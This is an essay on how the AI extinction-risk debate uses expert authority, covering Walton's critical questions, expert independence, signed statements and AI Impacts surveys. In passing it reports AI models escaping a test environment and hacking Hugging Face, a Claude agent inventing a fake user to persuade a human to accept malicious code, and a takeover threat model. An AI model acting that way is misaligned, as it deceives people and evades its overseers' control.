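# Appeals to expert authority in the debate over AI risk

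## When an expert's opinion is evidence

An appeal to authority is an argument that a claim is true, or more likely true, because one or more experts believe it. Such appeals are common in the debate over existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Few people can judge the technical arguments for themselves, so both sides cite people who seem to know better. Those who want to raise the alarm cite surveys of researchers and the 2023 statement on extinction risk that many prominent researchers signed, while those who want to reassure cite prominent researchers who reject the fear.

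Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote down the alarming version in August 2024, as the last entry in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. AI Impacts is a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. Grace and Young give two premises and leave the conclusion to the reader:

1. AI researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI risk, certain social scientists and a few others are in the best position to judge how large the risk is.
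2. The median member of these groups often gives it a substantial probability, for example 0.4% to 5%.
3. Therefore the risk deserves a substantial degree of belief.

The range in premise 2 is wide, from 0.4% to 5%. The wiki version, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, includes only the 5% figure.

The argument has a mirror image:

1. AI researchers are in the best position to judge how large the risk is.
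2. Most of them are not worried.
3. Therefore the fear is unfounded.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who takes AI risk seriously, includes the appeal to expert authority among the objections in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). His example comes from Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, who thought a "singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, exceedingly unlikely in the foreseeable future, and added that "most researchers at the forefront of AI research" agreed.

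Both versions of premise 2 can be true at once, even though the two arguments look like opposites. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks it probably won't happen, and may truthfully report not being worried. One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it did not separate "possible" from "likely", and that a 5% figure could only support "possible". The opposing argument has a similar gap, because a danger is not unfounded just because most experts consider it unlikely.

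### The fallacious form and the evidential form

An expert's opinion can make a claim more likely to be true, but treating that opinion as proof is a fallacy. In 2023, as Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* recounts, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said flatly that AI will not take over the world. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, had told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. A listener can adjust an estimate of the risk in response to these answers without committing the fallacy, as long as neither answer is taken to settle the matter.

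LibreTexts' *Evaluating Claims to Expertise* explains that appeals to experts are never deductively valid, because even the best experts make mistakes. They can still be strong inductive arguments, and they are stronger when the experts are better and more of them agree. The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *On a razor's edge* (2014), calls the argument defeasible, meaning that it holds until someone gives a good reason against it. In Walton's original version, if E is an expert in some domain, E asserts A, and A belongs to that domain, then A "may plausibly be taken to be true". Treating E as infallible makes the argument a fallacy. Walton also warns of a halo effect, in which listeners give an authority too much credit. A clever arguer can exploit this by making anyone who questions the expert look presumptuous.

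Moti Mizrahi thinks even the evidential form is weak. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi observes that every version of the argument, however many premises it has, assumes that expert judgments count as evidence. Elsewhere Mizrahi cites studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi has reduced the argument to "Expert E says that A, therefore A" and left out the conditions that separate good cases from bad ones. Separately, an expert who does slightly better than chance still supplies a little evidence, so the studies affect how far a listener should move toward the expert's claim. Only an expert at or below chance would give no reason to move toward it.

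When AI Impacts posted the ten arguments to LessWrong, a forum with many readers who follow AI risk closely, one reader was surprised that expert opinion was voted the least compelling. Another replied that expert opinion is not what makes AI dangerous, and that the experts themselves had not been convinced by it. This commenter granted that expert belief is evidence but thought the underlying reasons were better evidence. That is correct for readers who can follow the reasons, but those who can't have to rely on the experts' testimony.

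### Walton's six questions

In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction from AI within a decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the media had failed to distinguish which matters Coxon was in a position to speak about. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies believe, because he spent about three years inside them. Marcus is less willing to rely on lab staff about whether AI would annihilate humanity, because he sees less reason to credit them with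 knowledge outside their technical field, such as how wars go.

The distinction is a good one, though it isn't enough to dismiss Hubinger's estimate. Neither Hubinger nor Marcus specializes in war, but part of the claim depends on whether anyone will be able to control a superintelligent system, which is a technical question that Hubinger works on.

Walton has a standard set of six questions for sorting out such cases:

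1. Expertise: how credible is this person as an expert? One critic dismissed Coxon as an entry-level employee, although he had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years.
2. Field: does the claim belong to the person's own field? Someone who builds language models well may know little about biological weapons or military strategy.
3. Opinion: what did the person assert, and does it imply the claim? Hinton's "not inconceivable" does not imply that extinction is likely.
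4. Trustworthiness: is the person reliable as a source? LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the danger, whereas Hinton had just left Google in order to speak more freely.
5. Consistency: do other experts say the same? Hinton and LeCun shared a prize for the same line of research and disagree about where it leads.
6. Backup evidence: does the assertion rest on evidence? Hubinger pointed to the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, but a listener may still ask why that makes the figure 10% and not 1%.

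Some of these questions defeat an argument just by being asked, while others need support first. Walton handles this by setting the burden of proof separately for each question, an approach he built into a computer model of argument called Carneades. If a listener asks for backup evidence, whoever cites the expert must supply some, or the argument fails. If a listener challenges the expert's honesty or suggests that other experts disagree, the argument stands until the listener backs up the challenge. So a person who quotes Hubinger's 10% must be able to say what supports it, and a person who accuses Hubinger or LeCun of speaking for an employer's benefit must support the accusation.

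The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of the studies with drug-company sponsors. A gap like this gives an outsider grounds to discount a whole class of testimony as biased, without showing that any individual lied. Goldman adds that bias is much harder to detect when it runs through an entire field, because the colleagues who might confirm an expert's opinion are then biased too.

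### Expert by status, expert by reliability

People who cite experts often recommend deference, which means moving one's belief toward an expert's because the expert holds it, without checking the reasons. Whether this is good advice depends on what makes someone an expert. Worsnip contrasts two conceptions in *Deference to Experts*. On the status conception, an expert is anyone the public treats as a privileged authority on a subject. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone whose public statements on the subject have a good record of being right.

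Prizes, professorships and senior posts at AI companies give people visible status. But people with status can be misinformed, or biased by what attracts funding, and some of them lie. Deferring to all of them is therefore bad advice. It is also impossible in the debate over AI risk, because Hinton and LeCun both have very high status and disagree with each other.

Deferring to a reliable expert is justified almost by definition, but outsiders have trouble telling who is reliable. Checking whether someone has usually been right about a subject requires an independent way of knowing the answers, and anyone who has that is already something of an expert. As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with public status as experts unless there are strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. This is workable, but it doesn't settle what counts as a strong positive reason, and people who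 distrust the AI companies or the safety researchers will believe they already have one.

Goldman's partial solution is that some statements only experts can assess today become easy for everyone to assess later. Hardly anyone in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If somebody keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer expertise without understanding the method. The same check works for many predictions about AI, such as the date by which a system will pass a given test, but it does not work directly for predictions of extinction. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be alive to check the prediction, and if a deadline passes safely, that does not refute a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of extinction. A track record therefore has to come from other predictions, and Grace and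 Young raise the objection of whether anyone has shown skill at forecasting speculative events so far ahead.

Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert", in which an expert knows the evidence, the arguments and the opinions of the main researchers but may be wrong about the principal question. While it remains an open question whether AI poses an existential risk, an outsider can confirm at most that someone on either side is an expert in this weaker sense.

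### Agreement in odds

The evidential form leaves open how much more likely a claim becomes. Probability theory gives an answer if one can say how an expert would behave in each case. The relevant quantity is the likelihood ratio:

probability that the expert asserts the claim if it is true ÷ probability that the expert asserts it if it is false

Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a listener starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and each expert is twice as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false. For example, each expert might warn of a real danger 60% of the time and of a nonexistent one 30% of the time. Each expert who asserts the claim then doubles the listener's odds.

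| Experts who agree | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 2 to 19 | about 10% |
| Two, independent | 4 to 19 | about 17% |
| Three, independent | 8 to 19 | about 30% |
| Three, but the third only repeats the first | 4 to 19 | about 17% |

The doubling is an assumption for illustration. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI researchers on extinction, and it could be much higher or barely above 1. If it equals 1, the expert's opinion doesn't change the odds. The ratio is 1 for a commentator who would predict catastrophe from any new technology, and for an executive who would call the product safe whatever the facts. A denial can also lower the odds. If an expert is twice as likely to deny the claim when it is false as when it is true, the denial halves the odds from 1:19 to 1:38, a probability of about 2.6%.

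The last two rows of the table differ only in the experts' independence, the degree to which each reached a view separately and so adds evidence the others did not. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The number of followers is irrelevant because they would agree with the guru whether the guru was right or wrong. Goldman shows that someone who adopts the first expert's view only 80% or 40% of the time also adds nothing, provided that the percentage is the same whether the view is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add evidence, a second expert must be more likely to disagree with the first when the first is wrong. This can come from having separate evidence or from seriously testing the first expert's reasons before agreeing. In the table's example, a third expert who checked the first one's reasoning might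 multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, which would give 6 to 19, or 24%.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea, but disputes the general principle. He holds that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumors are unconvincing. A follower can be informative in at least one way. The calculation treats the first expert's reliability as known, but a novice does not know it. If well-informed people choose to follow one researcher and not another, their choice may be evidence of which of the two deserves trust.

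Philosophers also disagree about how much independence a novice should presume. Jennifer Lackey, whose view Worsnip reports, thinks it implausible that real experts have none, since they check one another's work. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume independence until there is evidence against it. Goldman rejected this because people in one field often take their views from the same few sources. Goldman's caution seems the better starting point in the AI case. Grace and Young note that their ten arguments often do not use "independent evidence". If several researchers came to worry through the same argument, a flaw they all missed would mislead them all. The same holds for researchers who are calm because a few respected figures are calm. The number of experts on each side therefore cannot decide between the argument and its mirror image. A small group can outweigh a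 large one if its members are more reliable and reached their views more independently.

If the listener's starting estimate in a calculation like this already came from a survey of experts, multiplying it by those same experts' agreement counts them twice. An expert who answers "5%" is also not asserting that extinction will happen. That answer is a reason for someone who had put the risk at one in a thousand to raise their estimate, and for someone who had put it at one in two to lower it.

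## Signed statements and famous names

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known appeal to authority in the debate over AI risk. It consists of a list of names and one sentence, to the effect that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

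Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, kept its statement on AI risk to 22 words so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could sign it. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the organizers first showed it to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. It then reached several large AI companies, where some employees signed. More than 350 people had signed by publication. Their signatures may not all be independent judgments, because later signers could have known that Hinton supported the statement.

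The stated aims of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take them seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. Hendrycks told Roose that many researchers had voiced concern only in private, and that even people in the field wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers".

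Staff checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signers included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. A US congressman, several climate scientists and a former president of Estonia also signed. Meta's leaders and LeCun did not.

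### What a signature asserts

The sentence gives no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would come about. The phrase "should be a global priority" combines a factual claim, that AI could cause extinction and people can reduce the chance, with a value judgment, that this deserves effort comparable to the effort against pandemics and nuclear war. People can reach the same judgment from very different views of the facts, and the list of names doesn't show those differences. One signer may think the risk is 50%, while another may put it at 0.1% and reason that 0.1% of eight billion lives is eight million, which is enough to justify making it a global priority.

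The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its publication he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear weapons, is a risk worth taking seriously without panic, and he admitted that he had paid too little attention to the word "extinction".

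In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that recent advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would wipe out humanity. They still rejected the signed statement's claim that reducing this risk was a global priority.

Walton's question about what the expert actually asserted should therefore come first. A signature is good evidence that the signer thinks the danger deserves attention, but poor evidence for any particular probability. The center blurred this distinction in its publicity. Its press release was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and the text described the coalition of signers as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, which a list of names can't do.

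### Self-interest

Some critics thought the companies were advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalls its columnist Brian Merchant's argument from that March that talk of the apocalypse is good marketing for someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because it makes the product sound powerful. The tech writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected that the warning was linked to the executives' calls for regulation. This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Lazar and colleagues made it too, warning that the industry leaders who signed had proposed interventions that would "further cement their power".

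The usual reply is that many signers had nothing to sell. Of the first fifty signers, roughly twenty listed a post at a university or research institute, and about as many were at companies that build AI. A professor of climate science gains nothing from a licensing system for chatbots, and Hinton had already left Google. Without the company employees, the list still includes Hinton, Bengio and Russell. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the whole statement as marketing, but it doesn't show that Altman signed in good faith.

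Lazar and colleagues also questioned the signers' sincerity, arguing that industry leaders who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centers at once. Defenders of the statement answered that a company that stops alone only gives the lead to less careful rivals, so governments have to act for everyone. This is plausible, but an executive with no intention of stopping would say the same, so the answer doesn't settle the leaders' motives.

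### Selection

A list of signatories shows who signed a statement, but not what share of the field agrees with it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people heard from differ from the rest. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, raised the point in *Existential Risk?* (2023). He respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI would cause extinction. He cited the computer scientist Chris Manning, who said the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" that builds useful software and does not share this fear.

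The number of people who sign a statement does not show how much of their field agrees with it. If 2% of a field of 20,000 researchers sign, the list has an impressive 400 names. Those 400 could be one in five of 2,000 supporters, if 10% of the field agrees, or one in forty of 16,000 supporters, if 80% agrees. Readers also cannot tell from the list who declined to sign and who was never invited.

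This hardly matters for the center's stated purpose, because a few hundred names are enough to disprove the belief that only a handful of researchers were worried. But the list is misleading when cited as the view of the whole field. Manning's claim has the same weakness, since Ng passed it on without a count, and people who stay quiet may be calm, worried or busy. Estimating the share of researchers who are worried requires a survey, and surveys also have selection problems.

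### Attention to present harms

The third complaint is that the sentence draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Lazar and colleagues pointed to worsening inequality and to governments and corporations using AI against individual freedom. They guessed that most signers themselves thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. If so, the more urgent problems should come first.

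Defenders replied that societies can recover from inequality or concentrated power but not from extinction, and that a problem this hard needs work long before it arrives. The second argument is stronger, because a sufficiently entrenched regime might also be permanent. The guess about timing also looks weaker now, at least to Hinton, who by late 2026 was warning that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed.

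The complaint that warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns can be partly tested. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. This is evidence against the idea that such warnings distract individual readers. Funders and regulators could still shift their attention, which the experiment did not measure. The complaint is about priorities, so accepting it gives no new reason to think extinction less probable.

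### What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun hold

Both sides cite Hinton, Bengio and LeCun more than any other experts. Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, but LeCun did not, and their views have since moved further apart.

Hinton has become more specific. By 2025 he was giving a 10–20% chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). In Toronto in November 2026 he admitted that he and his peers had spent their careers assuming that neural networks smarter than people would be a good thing. He now thinks nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. His main reason, quoted by Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, is that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things". He added that there are few examples in nature of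 a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

Bengio's case depends less on a high probability. AI Impacts lists him, for 2024, among those who have spoken favorably of the argument from catastrophic tools, that AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and makes them available to more people. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI without goals of its own. That October he told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Like the 2023 sentence, this claim mixes fact and value, and someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could agree with it.

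LeCun left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. On October 1, 2026, Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported his view in the words of that headline. That summer OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. LeCun blamed such incidents on leaky sandboxes, meaning badly sealed test environments, as Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, relates. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, covered an appearance in Seoul on October 12 at which LeCun gave his reasons at more length:

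- AI taking over the world is science fiction, and current AI is not smart enough to control humanity.
- Outside mathematics and software, current systems mostly reproduce knowledge that people have already accumulated.
- AI develops gradually and in many fields at once, so no system with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule.
- With proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft.

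Part of this does not conflict with Hinton's view, since he fears systems smarter than today's. The two men disagree about what happens before such systems arrive. If progress is gradual, engineers get many chances to notice and fix faults, as they did with aircraft. Hinton would have to reply that a slow arrival still ends with people trying to supervise something cleverer than they are. Neither man's prize helps to decide between these positions.

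The conflicts of interest have changed too. LeCun no longer speaks as a Meta executive, but his company would benefit if investors agreed that present systems are a dead end. He told the Seoul audience that robots need a completely new kind of AI, one that predicts what will happen next. His financial interest is a reason to ask for his evidence, some of which he gave, but not to assume he is insincere.

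### Rival laureates and a panel of five

The center's press release counted three Turing Award winners among the signers and named Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists. The third winner, Martin Hellman, is a cryptographer. On the other side, headline writers call LeCun a "godfather" of AI, as they do Hinton. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) introduces the Berkeley professor Michael Jordan as "the most influential computer scientist", a description from the journal *Science*. Jordan then calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He also applies the self-interest objection to people raising the alarm from outside the companies, saying that young people who resign from AI companies know they will attract attention and get to feel virtuous.

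A reader who sees only one of these lists will think the experts are united. Small panels can mislead similarly. In October 2025 The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and reported that "Three out of five said no". All five disclosed their interests, and only Snoswell reported any, a finished research project that OpenAI had funded.

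Five people are too few to represent a field, even when the editors who choose them are impartial. If a field were evenly split, a random panel of five would have a "no" majority half the time. Even if 70% of the field would answer "yes", about one random panel in six would have a "no" majority. Editors also do not pick panels at random, and yes-or-no answers do not show how large the panelists think the risk is.

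### Later open letters

Signed statements have kept coming, and the ones that ask for more tend to attract different signers.

| Date | Request | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause on developing the largest models | More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, few from the leading labs |
| May 2023 | That extinction risk be a global priority | More than 350, including the heads of three leading labs |
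| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public supports it | Hinton, Bengio and many public figures, but not the heads of those three labs |
| July 2026 | US support for tools that could slow AI development if necessary | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive |

A reader can learn more from a signature on the October 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute organized, than from a signature on the 2023 sentence, because the 2025 signers committed to a policy that would have serious drawbacks if the fear were mistaken. The reader still can't learn from it how likely a signer thinks the feared outcome is.

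The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that its signers wanted an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors. Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog, told Nolan that such agreement among bitter rivals was a warning to take seriously.

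This letter lacks the academics whose signatures answered the charge of self-interest in 2023. All 1,134 people who had signed on the first day worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anca Dragan, who had signed the 2023 statement as a Berkeley professor, signed this one as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Employees' testimony is valuable because they know things about their own systems that outsiders can't see. But Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an endorsement of the effort from OpenAI. Employees risk little when they sign with their employer's approval, so their signatures are weaker evidence of how worried they are.

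### The charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed binding rules that would require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture". He reasons that such rules impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb but the makers of small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September, Sacks had told the labs to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

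Sacks has a point about the costs, and Amodei does have a commercial interest. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a rule can favor large companies and also reduce a real danger. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models anyone can download and alter carry their own risks, so exempting them would leave a gap. The charge of regulatory capture is a reason to examine the design of the rules closely and to discount Amodei's testimony somewhat, but it doesn't apply to Hinton, who has no lab to protect. Sacks's own interests deserve the same scrutiny, since investors in startups gain from light regulation.

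### The Hinton Lectures

In lectures in Toronto on November 9–11, 2026, Paul Christiano supplied most of what the 2023 sentence left out. Christiano helped invent the standard technique for training chatbots on human ratings and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

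A week later, Christiano said the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). This is compatible with his earlier figure. If the risk is 10% in the first year and 25% in each of the next two, the chance of getting through all three is 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 51%. Christiano also said that much of the risk lies further out, and that racing ahead without precautions would push the first-year figure well above 10%.

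He spoke as a private citizen and urged AI developers, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms for now because thieves could steal the results, a request that seems unlikely to serve OpenAI's commercial interest. He also gave evidence that a listener can weigh without trusting him, such as a test in which a Claude agent invented a fake user to help persuade a human to accept its malicious code. The selection problem remains, however. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) describes a series, hosted by Hinton, meant to present leading AI safety researchers to the public, so it is no surprise that Hinton and his invited speaker agreed.

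### The 2024 persuasion poll

Grace and Young tried to find out whether citing experts persuades people. In 2024 they polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, about 500 of them in the main round, and published the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They recruited participants through Positly, an online service, and called the poll "small and scrappy".

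Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again. Ten were the arguments from the AI Impacts list. The eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3%. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, behind even the one about music. Grace found this interesting because people constantly use that argument in public to justify their concern.

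One reader suggested that the argument "failed" because participants deferred to the experts, as it invited them to do, and the experts' figures were lower than most participants' own. Across the poll, starting estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. Participants then read the experts' figures, which went no higher than 5%. Someone who gave the experts' 5% the same weight as their own estimate would drop from 11% to 8%, or from 24% to 14.5%. Someone who started at 1% would rise to 3%, but fewer participants started that low.

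The explanation fits the totals, but others are possible. The LessWrong readers who voted expert opinion last on the AI Impacts list had no estimate to revise, and one of them blamed the poor record of AI experts' past predictions. Chance may also have contributed. If Grace and Young divided the main round evenly, only about 45 people saw each argument, and at the average rates about nine of them would raise their estimates and seven would lower them. A few people answering differently could change the ranking.

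If the reader's account is right, participants who began below the quoted figure should have raised their estimates, which general distrust of experts would not lead them to do. Grace and Young released the individual responses, so anyone can check, but so few people saw the argument that the answer would be rough. A better test would show the same argument to two larger groups, quoting 5% to one and 30% to the other.

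## What surveys of experts asked and found

Surveys can give a rough idea of how many researchers are worried about AI, but people on both sides have cited them as proof of claims the respondents were never asked about.

### Etzioni's poll and the 10% claim

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". His evidence was a poll with one question. The field's main professional society, AAAI, had sent it to 193 of its Fellows, who are researchers with long and significant records. The question quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows answered:

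- In the next 10 years: 0%
- In 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- In more than 25 years: 67.5%
- Never: 25%

Etzioni's poll asked when superintelligence would arrive and did not mention any threat. He took answers of more than 25 years to mean that experts were not worried, calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that a danger can be real and still be more than 25 years away, as with climate change. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that the same numbers would have supported a headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

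Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had asked leading researchers about harm. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure combines mildly bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, so it doesn't show how many feared extinction. Etzioni answered, correctly, that his article had offered unique data. It showed that in 2016 most of the Fellows who replied thought superintelligence was far off, which is reassuring only to someone who thinks distant dangers can wait.

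In 2023, people who wanted to raise the alarm about AI made a similar mistake. AI Impacts had surveyed authors from two machine-learning conferences in the summer of 2022, and 738, or 17% of those it contacted, replied. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign against the harms of technology, then told viewers of their video *The AI Dilemma* that half of over 700 top researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt reported in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* that opinion pieces in the New York Times and Time repeated the claim.

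Most of the 738 respondents never saw the question, because AI Impacts gave its extinction questions to random subsets of them. In all, 149 people answered a question about AI in general, and 162 answered one about losing control of AI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who fact-checked the claim, counted 81 people who gave 10% or more, exactly half of the 162.

Mitchell's count is a fair correction of "half of over 700", but it doesn't make the finding worthless. A random sample of 162 people can represent 738 with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. As a check, AI Impacts also asked nearly everyone about "extremely bad" outcomes. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 559 people answered this question in 2022, and 48% of them gave such outcomes a probability of at least 10%. Harris and Raskin could therefore have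 said "about half of those who replied". Their claim about "half of AI researchers" was unsupported because 83% of the researchers contacted had not replied.

### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey on a much larger scale in October 2023. It wrote to 20,066 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, and offered them $50 for about 15 minutes of their time. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the results in October 2025. AI Impacts also ran a wave in 2024, but *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), an October 2025 defense of the survey's methods, described its results as "coming soon".

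Each respondent got one of three extinction questions at random. The general question asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction, or a "disempowerment" of humanity that was about as permanent and severe. The loss-of-control question replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question added "within the next 100 years" to the general question.

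Nearly all respondents also answered a question about outcomes. They were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
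|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

A median of 5% is the middle estimate of the chance of extinction when all the responses are ranked from lowest to highest, not the share of researchers who expect extinction. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 9% of respondents to the 2022 survey thought disaster at least as likely as not, up from 3% in 2016.

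Researchers' worry about AI did not grow between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT came out and hundreds of prominent people signed the extinction statement in that time. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey added researchers from four more publication venues, but those from the original two held much the same views as the rest.

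The 2023 survey also includes reassuring findings, so campaigners on either side can quote it accurately but selectively. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had.

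### The people who did not reply

If the 85% who did not reply were less worried than the 15% who did, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. This non-response bias could be large. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If non-respondents were half as likely to give such an answer, the share among everyone contacted would be about 27%, and if none of them would have given one, it would be about 7%.

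Grace thinks a large bias is implausible. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who began reached the end, so few people quit because of the extinction questions. Grace also found the same 5% median among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which meant a few conversations at most.

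This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the 5% figure, but weaker evidence about the people who did not respond. A researcher who thinks speculation about the future of AI is a waste of time may, for that reason, have both given the subject little thought and deleted the survey email.

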